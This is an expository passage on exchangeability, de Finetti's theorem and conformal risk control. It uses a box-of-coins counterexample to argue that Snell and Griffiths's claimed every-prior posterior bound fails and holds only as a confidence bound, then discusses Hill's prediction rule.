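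This view has a clear advantage for Pólya's urn, where nothing inside the urn fixes the long-run fraction of reds in advance. It also gives an account of learning from experience. According to *Ferguson's Dirichlet Process Breakthrough* (2026), induction requires a symmetry between past and future, which de Finetti's 1937 essay expressed as an invariance of probabilities. *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession* (2023) presents the theorem as an answer to David Hume's question of why the future should resemble the past. Under mild conditions, anyone who judges the tosses exchangeable must come to expect roughly the same frequency in future tosses as in those observed so far.

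The answer depends on judging the tosses exchangeable, and the theorem gives no reason to do so. De Finetti did not think one was necessary. *The Problem of Analogical Inference in Inductive Logic* (2016) calls his epistemology "distinctly non-foundationalist" and contrasts it with the early work of the philosopher Rudolf Carnap. In de Finetti's view, people start from the opinions they have and should revise them as coherence requires. Those who find exchangeability too strong can adopt a weaker symmetry, such as partial exchangeability, in which observations are interchangeable only within types (for example, patients within a hospital). De Finetti studied partial exchangeability and saw it as a form of reasoning by analogy.

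The drawback is that two coherent people can disagree about the same data. Suppose a tool makes no errors on 1,000 patients. Someone with a uniform ρ gives probability zero to the hypothesis that the tool will never err, however long the record grows. Someone who initially gave that hypothesis a probability of ½, and spread the rest evenly over all error rates, now gives it 99.9%. They may both be reasoning correctly, but their hospital needs a single answer.

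For a frequentist, the hospital's error rate is an unknown fact about the hospital. The staff have no frequencies from which to construct ρ, so they use a procedure whose bound holds at least 95% of the time, whatever the error rate is. People with different opinions can all accept that guarantee and check it by simulation.

Posterior probabilities have no such guarantee for each value of Θ. Suppose we report the smallest set of values whose posterior probability is at least 95%. In the box example, this set is {0.5} unless at least nine of the ten tosses land heads, in which case it contains both values. Over random picks from the box, the set contains Θ more than 95% of the time. But it contains the biased coin's value in only 74% of samples from that coin, so someone at an unusual hospital might reasonably object to this method.

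The problem can be worse when the prior is just a convenient default. *Confidence Distributions and Related Themes* describes the "length problem", in which we measure many quantities with independent normal errors of standard deviation 1 and want to estimate their length, the square root of the sum of their squares. With 100 quantities and a true length of 10, the errors add about 100 to the sum of squares, so the measured length is about 14. A flat prior on each quantity adds another 100, so the posterior for the length centres near 17, with a standard deviation of about 1. A 95% posterior interval would therefore almost never contain the true length.

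Abraham found a simpler failure when he computed the coverage of several intervals for losses of 0, ½ or 1. With the Jeffreys prior, a standard default, the 95% Bayesian interval had zero coverage for some distributions at all three sample sizes he tried. For instance, if every loss is 0, the interval leaves out the lowest 2.5% of the posterior, so it never contains the true mean of 0.

With enough data, the two approaches usually agree. If 90 of 100 tosses had landed heads, the coin from the box would almost certainly be the biased one.

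### A bound claimed for every prior

In *Conformal Prediction as Bayesian Quadrature*, Snell and Griffiths (2025) claim to have found a bound that holds with posterior probability at least 95% for every prior. They quote the physicist E. T. Jaynes, who imagined an astronaut on the way to Mars. The astronaut would take little comfort from a confidence statement about an imaginary population of spacecraft and would rather know the probability that their own will work.

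The method starts from n calibration losses at a fixed setting, each at most B. Let F be the distribution function of the losses, and define the level of a loss ℓ as F(ℓ), the fraction of all losses that are no larger than ℓ. For every continuous F, the levels of n iid losses are independent and uniform on [0,1]. The sorted levels divide the interval into n + 1 spacings U₁, …, Uₙ₊₁. These spacings have the Dirichlet distribution with all parameters equal to 1, so every way of dividing a length of 1 into n + 1 parts is equally likely.

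The expected loss L is the area under the quantile function, which gives the loss at each level. Within the i-th spacing, the quantile function is at most the i-th smallest observed loss, ℓ₍ᵢ₎, and within the last it is at most B. So L is at most

L⁺ = U₁ℓ₍₁₎ + … + Uₙℓ₍ₙ₎ + Uₙ₊₁B.

Since the actual spacings are unknown, Snell and Griffiths keep the observed losses fixed and draw the spacings from the Dirichlet distribution. Each has mean 1/(n + 1), so the mean of L⁺ is the quantity that conformal risk control keeps below its target α. Snell and Griffiths instead choose the smallest setting at which L⁺ is at most α with 95% probability. Their theorem states that for every b and every prior π,

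P(L ≤ b | ℓ₁, …, ℓₙ) ≥ P(L⁺ ≤ b).

The box of coins is a counterexample. If each tail counts as a loss of 1, then B = 1 and the ten tosses contain one loss. L⁺ is then the sum of two of the eleven spacings and has a Beta(2, 9) distribution, whose 95% quantile is 0.394. According to the theorem, the coin's loss rate is at most 0.394 with a posterior probability of at least 95%. But a fair coin has a loss rate of 0.5, and the posterior probability that the coin is fair is 71%, so the bound holds with a posterior probability of only 29%.

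The theorem's technical conditions do not exclude this example. The spacing law is exact only for continuous losses, but we can make the losses continuous by moving each 0 up and each 1 down by a random amount of at most 0.001. This adds no information about the coin and changes the bound by at most 0.001. Snell and Griffiths also require a prior that does not rule out the observed losses. This prior meets that condition, and spreading a millionth of its weight over all other loss rates would change the 29% by less than 0.01 percentage points.

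The last step of the proof is wrong because it uses the Dirichlet law for the spacings where it needs their law given the observed losses. The spacings have the same law under every F, so they are independent of Θ, but once we know the losses, their levels depend on which coin produced them. In the continuous version of the example, nine losses are close to 0. If the coin is fair, all nine have levels below 0.5, so given the data, the probability that all nine levels are below 0.5 is more than 71%. Under the Dirichlet law, the probability that at least nine of ten levels are below 0.5 is 1.1%.

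### What remains of the bound

The bound is still valid as a confidence bound. It has the same formula as the upper endpoint of an interval suggested by Gaffke's 2005 work. Learned-Miller and Thomas (2019), in *A New Confidence Interval for the Mean of a Bounded Random Variable*, conjectured that this interval has guaranteed coverage. Vlassis and Thomas (2026), in *An Exact Distribution-Free Test for Means of Nonnegative Random Variables*, proved the underlying conjecture. If Snell and Griffiths's theorem were true, we could have proved this bound's coverage in one line by averaging the posterior statement over all datasets.

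For iid losses, the 95% quantile of L⁺ is therefore at least as large as the expected loss in at least 95% of samples. The transfer result extends this guarantee to infinitely exchangeable losses, with the latent mean in place of the expected loss. If losses never increase as the setting increases, the argument Bates and colleagues used for their own rule extends the guarantee to the setting that Snell and Griffiths choose.

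*On the Order-Conditional Optimality of Gaffke's Bound* (2026) cautions that when independent losses have different means, the lower version of the bound applies to the largest mean, not to the average of the means. This does not matter for exchangeable losses, because they all have the same mean given Θ.

The two-sided interval is also narrow. Ming, Ramdas and colleagues (2026) prove in *A triply efficient finite-sample confidence interval for bounded means* that its width approaches that of the bell-curve interval as n grows. For 0/1 data, the two-sided interval is the Clopper–Pearson interval. In Abraham's comparison, with ten losses of 0, ½ or 1, its average width was 0.47, compared with 0.73 for Hoeffding's interval, and its coverage never fell below 96.3%.

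L⁺ also has a Bayesian reading, though it doesn't work for every prior. *Posterior inference via Hill's prediction model* (2026) describes a Pólya urn that starts with the observed values. The urn's long-run fractions have the same kind of Dirichlet distribution, a construction known as the Bayesian bootstrap. If we add one ball for the worst possible loss, the long-run average of the draws has the distribution of L⁺. The bound is thus a posterior quantile for someone who expects future losses to behave like draws from this urn. For 0/1 losses, such a person gives more weight to high loss rates, so the bound is also safe under many ordinary priors. With one loss in ten and a uniform prior, for example, the limit of 0.394 holds with a posterior probability of 96.7%. The box example is an exception because its prior puts nearly all its weight on a rate above the limit.

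### Snell and Griffiths's experiments

Snell and Griffiths ran two experiments of 10,000 trials each and counted how often the expected or observed test loss exceeded its target, aiming for at most 5% of trials. In the first experiment, each trial used ten simulated calibration losses, and the target was an average loss of 40%. Each loss was the fraction of four random numbers above the chosen setting. In the second, each trial randomly split a set of photographs into 1,000 for calibration and 3,952 for testing. The loss was the fraction of objects in a photograph that the model missed.

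| Method | Failures, simulated losses | Failures, photographs | Labels returned per photograph |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Conformal risk control | 20.92% | 43.76% | 2.93 |
| Bates and colleagues' method with Hoeffding's bound | not tested | 0.0% | 3.57 |
| Snell and Griffiths's method | 0.11% | 5.11% | 3.04 |

The failures of conformal risk control don't violate its guarantee, which covers only the average loss. The results for the photographs are good evidence that L⁺ is less conservative than Hoeffding's bound. But both experiments draw new calibration samples from the same source, so they measure coverage and can't test a claim about posterior probabilities under every prior.

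Later papers have used the bound without disputing the theorem. *Bayesian Conformal Prediction as a Decision Risk Problem* (2026) uses L⁺ to limit how often a chosen threshold has too little coverage, a purpose for which a confidence bound is enough. Lou and Luo (2026), in *Weighted Bayesian Conformal Prediction*, accept the claim for every prior and extend it to reweighted data. They remark that their argument uses only the fact that the random weights are nonnegative and sum to 1. If that were enough, we could put all the weight on the smallest observed loss and conclude that the expected loss never exceeds it.

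In Lou and Luo's experiments with 200 calibration cases, Snell and Griffiths's method exceeded a 10% target in 2.6% of trials when the calibration and test data came from the same distribution. When the test cases came more often from the noisy part of the range, it exceeded the target in 92.3% of trials, while Lou and Luo's reweighted version did so in 5.0%. In another simulation with shifted test cases, the original method's failure rate rose from 28.2% with ten calibration cases to 100% with 250, because the extra data tightened its bound for the wrong distribution.

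### When a prediction rule is Bayesian updating

If we also used the Dirichlet law after seeing the losses, the next loss would be equally likely to fall in any of the n + 1 gaps around the sorted losses, whatever their values, because each spacing has mean 1/(n + 1). Bruce Hill proposed this rule in 1968, and Datta and colleagues trace the case of two observations to Harold Jeffreys in 1939. Fisher objected that such probabilities made sense only as frequencies under repetition.

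Exchangeability makes all ranks of the next loss equally likely before the data are seen, which is all conformal prediction needs. Hill's rule uses the same probabilities after the data are seen. Datta and colleagues ask whether Hill's rule could be Bayesian updating. By de Finetti's theorem, anyone whose beliefs about the losses are infinitely exchangeable predicts by averaging the possible latent distributions, weighted by their posterior probabilities. A rule therefore counts as Bayesian if some prior ρ produces all of its predictions.

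They prove that no ρ produces Hill's rule at every sample size. One observation is enough for a contradiction. Suppose that ties never occur and that the second loss exceeds the first with probability ½, whatever the first loss is. Then for any cut-off c, the probability that the first loss exceeds c and the second is larger still is ½ · P(first loss exceeds c). In this event both losses exceed c, and when they do, exchangeability makes either order equally likely, so the probability is also ½ · P(both exceed c). The two expressions are equal only if the second loss exceeds c whenever the first does. Since this holds for every c, the losses must be equal, which contradicts the assumption that ties never occur.

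The proof relies on countable additivity, the usual axiom that the probabilities of infinitely many mutually exclusive events add up to the probability that one of them occurs. Hill showed that his rule is possible without this axiom. But according to Datta and colleagues, David Lane and William Sudderth proved that a person with such probabilities would accept an infinite collection of bets that together guarantee a loss.

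*Posterior inference via Hill's prediction model* uses the rule in a more limited way, applying it repeatedly from the observed data onward to generate future observations. The sequence is asymptotically exchangeable, so each run converges to a distribution, and the variation among these distributions across runs serves as a posterior. This is compatible with the impossibility result because the sequence becomes exchangeable only in the limit.

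Datta and colleagues also prove that conformal and Bayesian rules coincide only on a topologically small subset of all prediction rules. This result is weaker than it sounds because the proof doesn't use any property of Bayesian rules. It shows that conformal rules, once converted into full probability distributions, discard some of the data and therefore form a small set by themselves.

Their example with covariates shows a more practical difference. An outcome Y is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 + x, where x lies between 0 and 1. Split conformal prediction with the usual residual score gives the same interval at every x. With a large calibration sample and 90% coverage, that interval is about ±2.5 if x is uniform and about ±2.1 if small values of x are more common, even though the distribution of Y at each x is the same in both cases. Someone who knew that distribution would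 use ±1.6 at x = 0 and ±3.3 at x = 1, however common those values were.

Datta and colleagues therefore recommend keeping a full probability model for updating and using conformal prediction as a final check. Full conformal prediction can also score each possible outcome by its predictive density under a Bayesian model. *The Interplay between Bayesian Inference and Conformal Prediction* (2025) reports that this score is optimal, on average over the prior, among methods with at least the same coverage. A poor prior may make the prediction sets larger than necessary, but exchangeability still guarantees their coverage.
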